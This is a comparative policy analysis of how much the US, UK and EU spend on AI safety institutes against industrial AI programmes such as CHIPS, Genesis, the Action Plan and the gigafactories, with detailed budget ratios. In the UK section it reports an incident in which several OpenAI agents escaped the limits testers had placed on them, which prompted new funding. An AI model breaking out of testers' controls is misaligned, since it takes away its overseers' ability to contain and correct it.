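Congress passed the CHIPS Act in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and more than a year before any country had an AI safety institute. Its sponsors worried about shortages of ordinary chips during the pandemic and dependence on factories in Taiwan. NIST still describes the aim as a secure domestic supply of "mature and leading-edge technologies".

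Mature chips are older designs that control car engines, medical devices and weapons. Texas Instruments won up to $1.6 billion for factories that make these chips, which have little to do with training AI models. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, won up to $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona. Their most advanced production lines can make AI processors, but also make chips for phones and personal computers. Memory is even harder to classify, because AI data centres use enormous amounts of it and many other products use it too.

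The $39 billion of manufacturing money, spread over five years, comes to $7.8 billion a year, a ratio of 1 to 780 against CAISSI's $10 million. If half of the money is for AI, the ratio is 1 to 390, and if a fifth is, it is 1 to 156. The AI share may grow without any new decision in Washington, since a factory subsidised to make phone chips can switch to AI processors when demand shifts.

### The Genesis Mission

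The Genesis Mission is a closer match for CAISSI than the CHIPS Act is, because it is entirely about AI. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train AI models and use them to plan and run experiments. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission had to start with funds that Congress had already provided.

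One such fund was $150 million for scientific AI models in the July 2025 tax and spending law. In December 2025 the department announced investments of more than $320 million in the mission, which probably include the $150 million. The two sums are 15 times and more than 32 times CAISSI's $10 million. Neither includes the supercomputers, which the department had built for other purposes and would be running anyway.

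For 2027, the administration wants to put more money into the Genesis Mission while cutting the agencies that carry it out. The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports that the National Science Foundation would concentrate on AI, quantum research and the Genesis Mission, while its total budget would fall from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The news service FYI reports in *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* that the administration has also proposed cutting $1.1 billion from the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Under such a plan, if a scientist moved from another project to a Genesis one, the cost of their work could be counted as Genesis spending without any increase in total government spending.

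The $5 billion pledged for the Genesis Mission in July 2026 is 500 times CAISSI's yearly budget, but some of it may be existing laboratory budgets under a new name or contributions from companies. As of late November, Congress had not yet approved any part that relies on 2027 appropriations. The $5 billion is therefore an upper limit on the new federal money, and the true amount could be far smaller. Even the full sum, if spread over five years, would be 100 times CAISSI's budget each year.

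### The ratios

| Comparison | Industrial programme | CAISSI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act total against one year of CAISSI | $52.7 billion | $10 million | 1 to 5,270 |
| CHIPS Act total spread over five years | $10.5 billion a year | $10 million | 1 to 1,050 |
| Commerce's chip money against all CAISSI appropriations, 2022 to 2026 | $50 billion | $30 million | 1 to 1,670 |
| Commerce's chip appropriation for 2026 | $6.6 billion | $10 million | 1 to 660 |
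| Planned chip commitments in 2026 | $10.6 billion | $10 million | 1 to 1,060 |
| Planned chip commitments in 2027 | $7.0 billion | $27 million requested | 1 to 260 |
| Genesis Mission investments announced in December 2025 | $320 million | $10 million | 1 to 32 |
| Genesis Mission pledge of July 2026 | $5 billion | $10 million | 1 to 500 |

Congress gave the institute at most $30 million over the five years of CHIPS funding, with no appropriation in 2022 or 2023, so the ratio to Commerce's CHIPS money is 1 to 1,670. The usual correction, dividing the CHIPS total by five, wrongly assumes that the institute received $10 million in each of those years. The 2026 ratio of 1 to 660 is better for CAISSI partly because so much of the chip money came earlier.

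A ratio of appropriations is not useful for 2027, because Commerce's chip programmes are due no new money and CAISSI would receive more than them even with $10 million. The ratio of 1 to 260 is more informative, but it depends on Congress granting CAISSI the full $27 million. If CAISSI stays at $10 million, the ratio becomes 1 to 700.

The fairest comparison with the CHIPS Act is 1 to 660, because both figures are appropriations for the same year. It overstates the gap between funding for AI industry and AI safety, since much of the chip money is not for AI. The Genesis ratio of 1 to 32 avoids this problem but leaves out most of the laboratories' computing and staff. The true ratio probably lies between the two, and agencies would have to record what they spend on AI to narrow that wide range.

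### The administration's case

The administration presents its AI spending as part of a contest with China. In its submission, NIST describes a "battle for global leadership" in critical technologies and justifies CAISSI in the same terms, as a way to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad. On this view, testing is one of several tools for winning, and a country that lost its chip supply or its lead in AI would have little influence over the safety of AI systems worldwide. The administration justifies the cuts elsewhere at NIST differently. McKenzie quotes its complaint of "wasteful spending" and a "radical climate agenda" at the agency.

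The administration also expects companies to do much of the safety work. In September 2026 Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. This has some merit, because developers know their own models best and can pay for far more testing than CAISSI can. But the administration has not said how it will check whether they keep to the pact. A government body should do that checking, and CAISSI is poorly placed to do it with a small budget and no permanent director.

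A stronger defence is that this administration did not choose the CHIPS Act. Congress passed it under President Biden, and in March 2025 Trump urged lawmakers to repeal it. The headline ratio of 1 to 5,270 therefore compares one administration's decision with an institute's budget under another. Trump's own 2027 request would nearly triple the centre's funding while cutting almost everything around it. IFP, which thinks the centre needs $84 million a year, calls the request a meaningful increase. It adds that officials drew up the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models with much stronger hacking skills than earlier ones.

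The administration did not have to wait for Congress to act on that. IFP estimates that about 70 percent of NIST's research account is flexible and that the Commerce Department could also draw on a fund for one-off expenses. Congress has limited this freedom. Agencies need the appropriations committees' approval before they take money from any programme listed in the 2026 statement, according to Federal Budget IQ, and the same statement capped the centre at $10 million. But the department could have asked for that approval and might well have got it, since the chairman of the House Science Committee and its bill's author both favoured more money.

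## United Kingdom: an institute funded from within the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The British government plans to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) £240 million over the four years to March 2030, and in October 2026 it promised another £120 million. The £240 million is part of a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main programme for AI computing, companies and skills. The rest of the plan gets about £7.30 for every £1 that goes to the institute.

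The American ratio, 1 to 660, is about 90 times as wide, and the differences in programme spending and institute budgets contribute almost equally to that gap. At about $1.34 to the pound, the US chip appropriation for 2026 was 11 times the British plan's yearly amount, while AISI's yearly budget is eight times CAISI's.

### From the taskforce to £60 million a year

The institute's funding goes back to April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* shows that ministers wanted the money to pay for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", with pilots in public services within six months. They also expected the taskforce to help steer about £900 million that they had set aside for a supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing for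 researchers. Later comparisons, including the one by IAPS, still treat the £100 million as the institute's first budget.

The government did not say what period the £100 million covered or how much of it went to safety. If all of it had gone to safety work over the two years to March 2025, the institute and its predecessor would have had £50 million a year from this source. The real amount was probably lower.

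In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran the institute, published firmer yearly figures in its research plans. DSIT allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The last four years total the £240 million that Chancellor Rachel Reeves had promised in the June 2025 Spending Review, so the October plan contained no new money.

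DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending, because it intended to move money between years and programmes. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year, which is 11 times AISI's budget for the following year. Parliament's papers add little detail. In its revised estimate for 2025/26, DSIT (2026) combined AI with broadband, the communications regulator and the data protection regulator in a single line worth £346.7 million.

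In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government divided up DSIT's work. AISI went to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, went to a new business and science department. The £240 million began as a share of one department's settlement, but the institute's spending will now be harder to follow because it will appear in different accounts from most of the industrial programme.

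### What a flat budget buys

A footnote to the October 2025 plan describes the £60 million a year as enough "to maintain current operations". It gives no reason for the initial £6 million cut (9 percent before inflation), though one-off costs in 2025/26 might explain the cut. The budget then stays flat in cash terms, so inflation reduces its value each year.

| Year | Planned budget | In 2025/26 prices, 2% inflation | In 2025/26 prices, 3% inflation |
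|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66.0 million | £66.0 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £58.8 million | £58.3 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £57.7 million | £56.6 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £56.5 million | £54.9 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £55.4 million | £53.3 million |

If inflation averaged 2 percent, the Bank of England's target, the institute's budget in the last year would be 16 percent lower in real terms than in 2025/26. At 3 percent inflation, it would be 19 percent lower. Preserving the value of £66 million would have cost £277 million over the four years at 2 percent inflation, £37 million more than the plan provided.

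General inflation may be the wrong measure, since salaries at AI companies can rise much faster than prices. But £66 million comes to about £660,000 for each of the institute's 100 or so technical staff, so much of it must go on things other than salaries. The institute could probably have kept its researchers on £60 million a year by giving fewer grants or buying less computing. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) credited the institute with testing more than 30 advanced models.

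The plan gives some indication of priorities because it divides a single department's research budget. Of the nine organisations and programmes it covers, only AISI and the UK's contribution to EU programmes receive less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. DSIT attributes the EU decrease largely to a guarantee that is winding down and a correction in what Britain pays. UKRI's budget rises by 8 percent between 2026/27 and 2029/30, while AISI's does not change. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) also gave the intelligence agencies a real-terms increase of £600 million. In 2025, then, ministers thought the institute worth keeping at roughly its existing size and put growth elsewhere.

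### The additional £120 million

That changed within a year. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits testers had placed on them. On 4 September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Its letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), listed the incident first among the matters on which the committee wanted an update. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the new money to this and other incidents during model testing, which had increased pressure on governments to act.

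The new Chancellor, John Healey, announced the £120 million on 24 October, before his first Budget on 28 October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) calls it "an additional £120 million investment" in testing, research and technical standards. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), in the newspaper City AM, reported that the Budget included the same amount. Neither the Treasury's entry for the institute nor Koopman's report gives the years the money covers.

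AISI's yearly budget depends heavily on the funding period, which has not been specified. If the money arrives evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year until March 2030. If it has to be spent in two years, AISI will have £120 million a year and then drop back to £60 million.

Another part of the package gives a weak clue to the period AISI's allocation covers. The Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry, and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists an extra £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If both figures describe the same money, it would last a little over two years, until roughly March 2029, when departments' current plans for day-to-day spending end. But AISI's allocation is in the research budget, which runs a year longer, and the Treasury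 may have given it a different period.

If all the new money comes before April 2030 and replaces none of the old, the institute's total for the four years rises by half, to £360 million. That is £83 million more than it would need to keep its 2025/26 budget in line with 2 percent inflation. The extra money therefore turns the real-terms cut in the 2025 plan into a real-terms increase, at least while it lasts.

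### The institute's share of the Action Plan

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that DSIT would get £2 billion to carry out the Action Plan in full and that £240 million "of that figure" would go to AISI. AISI would therefore get 12 percent of the total, and the rest of the plan would get £1.76 billion, or 7.3 times as much as AISI.

It is not certain that the £240 million was part of the £2 billion. *UK spending review*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the plan as worth "more than £2 billion" and later mentions the £240 million as a further pledge. If the institute's money was additional, the whole £2 billion would be industrial and the correct figure would be 12 percent. Civil Service World is more explicit, so 13.6 percent seems the better estimate. Both calculations assume that the £2 billion covers the same four years as the institute's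 money.

Funding an institute from within an industrial plan also makes the ratio more sensitive to small decisions, because each pound ministers move to the institute comes out of the rest of the plan. Moving £60 million from the rest of the plan to AISI would change the ratio from 1:7.3 to 1:5.7. An extra £60 million from outside the plan would change it only to 1:5.9.

### Computing, companies and research

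The other known parts of the settlement are a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI companies, and £48 million for PhD students through a scheme called TechExpert. Subtracting the sums for AISI, the Sovereign AI Unit and TechExpert from £2 billion leaves about £1.2 billion for the computing expansion and anything else in the plan.

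"Twentyfold" refers to computing capacity and can't be converted into a cost, because newer chips do more for the same money. DIGIT reported that in November 2025 the government began the process of spending up to £250 million on computing, alongside an offer of free computing to researchers and start-ups. The £250 million probably comes from the £1.2 billion.

The supercomputer at Edinburgh University is a separate commitment of up to £750 million. Scientists in every field will use it, so only part of its cost is for AI. Adding this sum to the £900 million promised for computing in 2023 could double-count spending, because the earlier figure already included a national supercomputer.

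The UK government has announced the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million several times. It first announced the money in June 2025, then included it in a £2.5 billion package in March 2026. BTW Media's *UK chancellor backs AI and quantum investment to drive growth* points out that the other £2 billion was for quantum technology, much of it over four to ten years. In June 2026 the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* called the unit "a £500 million new sovereign venture fund". The unit's support also includes a £100 million government competition for start-ups, so the prize money may come out of the same £500 million. Adding up these announcements would count the fund at least twice.

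The unit had bought few shares by the summer of 2026. *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* reports three equity investments and computing support for six companies. Leaving out the £500 million gives a ratio of 1 to 5.3 between AISI and the rest of the plan, but this excludes too much, because support such as free computing gives the state no asset to sell.

UKRI's £1.6 billion is the hardest sum to separate from the Action Plan. UKRI committed it to AI for the four years from 2026 to 2030, and the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* states that it includes work UKRI does on DSIT's behalf, some of which may well be part of the Action Plan. The notes to the announcement also identify two items that ministers had already announced, up to £137 million for AI in science and £36 million to upgrade a supercomputer at Cambridge. Together these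 make up 11 percent of the total. The full overlap could be much bigger, but the government has not published a reconciliation of the two programmes.

The industrial total over four years is between £2.5 billion, if UKRI's £1.6 billion is all part of the money for the Action Plan and Edinburgh, and £4.1 billion, if none of it is. The ratio of AISI's original £240 million to that total is between 1 to 10 and 1 to 17. The higher total is almost certainly too high, because UKRI does some of DSIT's work.

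### Private data centres

None of these totals includes what companies have promised to build. The government has announced five AI Growth Zones, where it hopes to attract data centres and jobs, and ministers often publicise private investment together with their own plans. One UK government press release includes a pledge by the British AI company Nscale to invest $2.5 billion in data centres over three years. This is about £1.9 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used in October 2026, more than the whole of the Action Plan outside AISI. Adding it to the plan would roughly double the ratio, from 1:7.3 to 1:15.

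### The October 2026 package

The £120 million for AISI was part of a much wider set of measures. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the total allocations announced on 24 October at £621 million, and the items listed by the Treasury and by Reuters add up to the same amount.

| Item | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Security |
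| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Security |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Security |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Security |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Industrial |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million | Industrial |
| Regional mayors' AI work | £30 million | Industrial |
| Research on AI's economic impact | £23 million | Neither |
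| Chip design academy | £18 million | Industrial |
| Prize for AI in public policy, at first in healthcare | £15 million | Industrial |

The £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund brings its announced total to £560 million and extends it to robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing. On Budget day Healey added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI systems that act outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. These additions bring the itemised total to £685 million. Koopman's figure of more than £700 million must include something else, perhaps the undisclosed sum for the National Cyber Security Centre to expand in Manchester.

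The four security items in the October announcement total £415 million, two-thirds of the £621 million. The industrial items total £183 million, which is 1.5 times AISI's share but less than half of the security total. Someone could cite this package, with correct arithmetic, to argue that Britain now puts safety first.

Most of the £415 million does not fund testing AI systems or studying their risks. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, with support from public money and credits from AI companies. The £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures would be useful against a natural epidemic. The vulnerability centre will use AI tools to find weak points in infrastructure. £25 million of the Cyber Shield is a fund for British AI and cyber companies, which could equally count as industrial support. The £40 million agentic unit is the closest of the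 Budget's new bodies to AISI's work, but it is not among the four items.

There is a reasonable argument for counting them anyway. If AI makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, defending against them reduces the harm AI does, whichever body does the defending. But a comparison on those terms should also include older spending of the same kind, such as the £210 million Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026. It would then measure how much Britain spends on security against AI-related threats rather than how well it funds its safety institute.

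### The ratios

The table covers the four years from April 2026 to March 2030. In the rows that include the October package, all of its money is assumed to fall in that period.

| Comparison | Industrial programme | Safety or security | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Action Plan against AISI | £2,000 million | £240 million | 1 to 8.3 |
| Action Plan without AISI | £1,760 million | £240 million | 1 to 7.3 |
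| Action Plan without AISI or Sovereign AI | £1,260 million | £240 million | 1 to 5.3 |
| With Edinburgh and UKRI, full overlap | £2,510 million | £240 million | 1 to 10 |
| With Edinburgh and UKRI, no overlap | £4,110 million | £240 million | 1 to 17 |
| Action Plan and October package against AISI | £1,943 million | £360 million | 1 to 5.4 |
| The same, counting all four security items | £1,943 million | £655 million | 1 to 3.0 |
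| All programmes and October package, full overlap | £2,693 million | £360 million | 1 to 7.5 |
| All programmes and October package, no overlap | £4,293 million | £360 million | 1 to 12 |

The best current estimate of the ratio of AISI's funding to that of the largest public programmes for AI research and computing is between 1 to 7.5 and 1 to 12. This includes programmes that ministers did not label part of the Action Plan. The true ratio is probably nearer 1 to 7.5 because of UKRI's work for DSIT and the Edinburgh machine's use in other sciences. All these figures are for planned spending. If the share purchases or the computing projects started slowly, the ratio of actual spending would be narrower, at least in the early years.

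### Arguments over the balance

Those who want more funding for AI capability argue that Britain depends too much on foreign technology. Narayan said when he presented the October package that the country "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argued in 2025 that public computing gives academics and start-ups an affordable way to train models and could keep AI available during disruption. After the Budget of November 2025, IT Brief UK's *Autumn Budget criticised for vague AI plans & lack of cyber focus* (2025) reported business leaders' doubts about the government's commitment to AI policy and infrastructure.

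The size of the sums supports part of this argument. The Action Plan outside AISI costs about £440 million a year, less than Nscale alone has pledged to spend on data centres each year. But that is also a reason to doubt that a modest increase could buy much independence. Moving AISI's entire £60 million a year to the industrial side would raise spending there by less than 14 percent, and Britain would lose its ability to test the foreign models it would still depend on.

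Critics who want more spent on security have mostly asked for better cyber defences rather than a larger AISI. Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of IO, complained in TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* (2025) that the Budget had no dedicated cyber security funding and would leave organisations to pay for managing the risk themselves. Healey's first Budget partly met this complaint with £154 million for the Cyber Shield, the vulnerability centre and public services. Tarek Nseir, co-founder of Valliance, welcomed its focus on safety but told City AM that businesses needed clearer guidance, which costs little compared with any sum in the package.

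Before October 2026, AISI's budget was due to shrink in real terms while models became more capable, so the case for giving it more money was stronger. That case now depends largely on when the extra money will arrive, which the Treasury has not specified. If most of it arrives in a single year, AISI will still have to fund its permanent staff from £60 million a year.

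## European Union: the AI Office beside InvestAI and the AI gigafactories

The initial funding of the European Union's AI Office was reportedly €46.5 million. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a target of €200 billion for AI investment, about 4,300 times as much. This ratio doesn't directly compare public spending on AI safety with public spending on industry, because the AI Office promotes AI as well as regulating it, and the €200 billion includes private money.

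The ratio is 1 to 22 against the €1 billion that the EU has firmly set aside for AI gigafactories, the very large computing sites it wants companies to build, and about 1 to 160 against the EU's yearly spending on AI research.

### An office without a budget line

The AI Office, part of the European Commission's digital department, has no named budget of its own, whereas British ministers allot AISI £60 million a year. The Office's officials hold Commission staff posts, general administrative spending covers their running costs, and Digital Europe, an EU programme for digital technology, can fund contracts for outside help. Calculating the Office's total funding therefore means adding up parts of budgets that also pay for other work.

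Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the €46.5 million figure to the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, but does not state the period it covers. If it covers five years, as the Center for AI Policy assumed for the EU's initial budget, it comes to €9.3 million a year.

If the AI Office really had only €9.3 million a year, salaries alone could use it up. Job postings for the Office in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000, or roughly €46,500 to €101,500. At those rates, 140 people would cost between €6.5 million and €14.2 million a year, before pensions, computing or contractors. On that budget, the Office could do little testing of its own.

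The Commission planned from the start to employ more than 140 people in the AI Office, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, and took about two years to reach that number. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

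The European Commission lists six units in the Office. The AI safety unit studies the most advanced models, and the regulation and compliance unit works on the AI Act more broadly. The other four cover robotics, AI for societal good, AI in health, and innovation and policy coordination. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the combined staff of the safety and compliance units at 71 around the start of August 2026. So about half of the Office works on enforcement and safety, and the rest mainly promotes or coordinates AI. The split is approximate because the policy coordinators may also do some work on the Act.

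Even the safety unit differs from AISI, because it supervises companies under a law. On 2 August 2026 the Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can now require developers to answer questions and, where necessary, to give it access to their models. AISI and its American counterpart get that access only if developers agree. The Office's legal power may be worth more than several million euros of extra budget, but it needs enough skilled staff to use it.

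### Short of money or short of people

Members of parliament and researchers have said for years that the Office is too small. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German MEP, called for at least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units alone. A report by the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

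Virkkunen was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model. Along with the staff numbers, she noted that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps and that developers would soon have to cooperate. The Commission expects about 40 more positions to open across the two units during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people, a little over half the number Voss wanted.

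Those positions may not relieve the existing staff. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the AI Act, proposed moving supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the Office. The Commission estimated that this and other new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The remaining 38 posts nearly match the number of positions due in 2027. If they are the same posts, the recruits will cover the new tasks, and staffing for the Office's existing work will stay about the same.

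More money might not solve the problem quickly either. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, to reach about 160. Some months later Virkkunen put the number at "more than 140", which suggests that it fell short. Transformer reported that hiring took so long that candidates accepted other jobs, and that staff must be EU citizens. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries were good by most standards but "don't compete" with those in AI. AISI can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality, and at least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025.

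A bigger budget under the same rules would probably fund fewer extra staff than the critics hope, but it could still pay for computing and outside evaluators.

### What the €200 billion contains

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) does not break the total down into public and private money. It gives a figure for only one part, a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, which is a tenth of the total.

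The Commission's first contribution to InvestAI was to come from existing programmes: Digital Europe, the research programme Horizon Europe, and InvestEU, which backs investments with guarantees. Member states could add money from their regional development funds, which also come from the EU budget. InvestAI therefore began largely with existing EU money, and other investors were expected to supply most of its growth.

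The European Commission describes the €20 billion for gigafactories as coming from private investors, the EU, the European Investment Bank and national governments. By July 2026, when the formal call for bids opened, the plan had grown from four gigafactories to as many as seven, and the total to about €30 billion. Private investors are now meant to supply at least €20 billion of that, and the EU and national governments up to €10 billion. The €20 billion in 2026 documents is therefore the private share, not the original total given in 2025.

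The even split of public funding comes from the *Tender Specifications* (2026) of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. The EU would pay up to €5 billion, a sixth of the €30 billion, and the participating countries would have to contribute at least as much. Only €1 billion of the EU's share is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, a successor to EuroHPC JU, and a separate funding decision.

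| | Medium gigafactories | Large gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in first phase, each | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion, each | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm EU money, each | €100 million | €200 million |
| Conditional EU money, each | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Maximum EU money, all sites | €2 billion | €3 billion |

(The chip numbers are equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor. Newer chips count for more than one.)

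The EU may pay less than these maximums, because its contribution cannot exceed 17 percent of what a site spends on computing equipment. A large gigafactory would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion, but EuroHPC JU estimates the whole cost of a site at €4 billion to €5 billion or more. A large site that cost €5 billion could get no more than €850 million from the EU, even if it spent the entire sum on computing equipment.

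The EU and the countries get computing time in return for this money. In 2025 the Commission planned a mix of grants and equity, but under the final terms the public authorities will be customers, paying in instalments for five years once a site is running. If they pay a market price, the payments include little subsidy in the ordinary sense, although a guaranteed customer makes it easier for a builder to borrow. The payments still belong in a budget ratio because taxpayers bear them, but they buy computing time that the public sector might otherwise have had to rent elsewhere.

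National contributions may include some EU money, because guidance that EuroHPC JU issued before the call let governments use EU recovery and regional funds for their share. Any such money would raise the EU's true contribution above €5 billion and lower the countries' by the same amount.

### AI Factories and gigafactories

The EU also has 19 AI Factories, which are easy to confuse with the gigafactories. They are public supercomputers with staff who help researchers, start-ups and smaller companies use them. Another 13 smaller centres, called antennas, complement them. In 2025 the Commission put combined EU and member-state support for AI Factories at €10 billion, separate from the €10 billion of public money planned for gigafactories.

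Companies will build and run the gigafactories, and most of the capacity will serve commercial customers. Each site is meant to be three to four times the size of the most powerful AI Factory, the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany. But JUPITER already has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips, so a medium gigafactory could be barely larger in its first phase. The firm €1 billion pays only for that phase, and the sites will reach the size politicians have advertised only if the next EU budget provides the money.

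Much of the spending on equipment will leave Europe. The chips will still come from America, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get them (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

### A call still waiting for bids

In January 2026 the Council adopted Regulation 2026/150, which allows EuroHPC JU to support gigafactories. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, which suggested strong interest, but the formal call has gone more slowly.

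Bidders originally had until 12 November 2026, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids alone was weak evidence of trouble, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. A further delay is stronger evidence. On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Some of the national money that has to match the EU's was therefore not yet firmly committed.

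El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported at the end of November that bidders for large sites now have until 30 December. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and construction to start that year. That leaves very little time between the deadline for medium sites and the decision.

As of early December 2026, the EU has chosen no gigafactory sites and paid nothing for computing time under the call. A winner can take up to 18 months after signing its contract to open its gigafactory, so the first payments may not begin until the second half of 2028. The EU would then pay the firm €1 billion to the companies at about €200 million a year until 2033.

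### The EU does not track its AI spending

The gigafactories are only one of the EU's AI programmes, and nobody has a reliable total for all of them. In its 2024 report on the EU's AI ambitions, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had not monitored AI investment systematically. It was also unclear how much each member state was supposed to contribute to the EU's targets, so there was no EU-wide overview.

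The auditors recommended that the Commission label AI spending across the whole EU budget, using the same criteria throughout. The European Commission (2024) refused in its published reply. It argued that the agreement behind the 2021–2027 budget requires such tracking only for climate, biodiversity and gender equality, that the laws governing other programmes do not guarantee the necessary data, and that collecting it would burden everyone who receives EU money. It also rejected national investment targets and AI-specific performance targets for the whole budget, but agreed to review the overall investment target and to monitor progress with the OECD.

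The Commission's objection has some force for regional funds, which national and local authorities spend on thousands of small projects. It is less convincing for the large programmes the Commission runs itself, because the Commission already labels AI projects in Horizon Europe. The legal part of the objection applies only to the current budget. Legislators could write the data requirement into the programmes for 2028 to 2034, which will have to supply most of the gigafactory money.

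The best available figure for research comes from the existing labels. Horizon Europe and Digital Europe together provided more than €3 billion for AI across 2021 and 2022, or about €1.5 billion a year, compared with a planned €1 billion. Some of this money funded work to make AI more robust and secure, so the total is not purely industrial spending.

### From 1 to 4,300 down to 1 to 22

The table compares each version of the industrial funding figure with the AI Office's €46.5 million. The last column counts only the about €23.6 million that would have gone to the half of the Office that works on enforcement and safety, assuming funding was proportional to staff numbers.

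| Industrial money | Amount | Whole Office | Enforcement and safety units |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI headline | €200 billion | 1 to 4,300 | 1 to 8,500 |
| Gigafactory call, all money | €30 billion | 1 to 650 | 1 to 1,270 |
| Gigafactory fund as announced in 2025 | €20 billion | 1 to 430 | 1 to 850 |
| Gigafactories, EU and national money | €10 billion | 1 to 215 | 1 to 420 |
| Gigafactories, EU money including conditional | €5 billion | 1 to 108 | 1 to 210 |
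| Gigafactories, firm EU money | €1 billion | 1 to 22 | 1 to 42 |

The row that includes national money is lopsided because it omits what member states spend on their own safety bodies, such as France's institute. The two rows with only EU money avoid this problem, but the timing of the spending is uncertain on both sides of the ratio. The Office has probably already spent a good part of its initial funding, while the gigafactory payments have not started.

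For the years when those payments are due, the comparison can use staff numbers instead. If the two units have 111 people by then, their salaries at 2025 rates would total between €5.2 million and €11.3 million a year. The €200 million a year for computing time is 18 to 39 times as much. The true gap would be narrower, because the units have costs besides salaries. If the EU also finds the conditional €4 billion and pays it at the same pace, the gap would be five times as wide unless the Office grew too.

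Unlike the British figures, these ratios leave out research. The EU spends €1.5 billion a year on AI research and €9.3 million a year on the whole Office, a ratio of about 1 to 160. Adding the firm gigafactory money would widen this to about 1 to 180, or by less if that money comes out of the same research programmes. This is the closest EU equivalent to the British range of 1 to 7.5 to 1 to 12, but it is much less certain because it relies on research spending from before the Office existed, an Office budget from a second-hand source, and a guess about how many years that budget covers. Even if the Office costs three times as much, research spending would still be more than 50 times larger.

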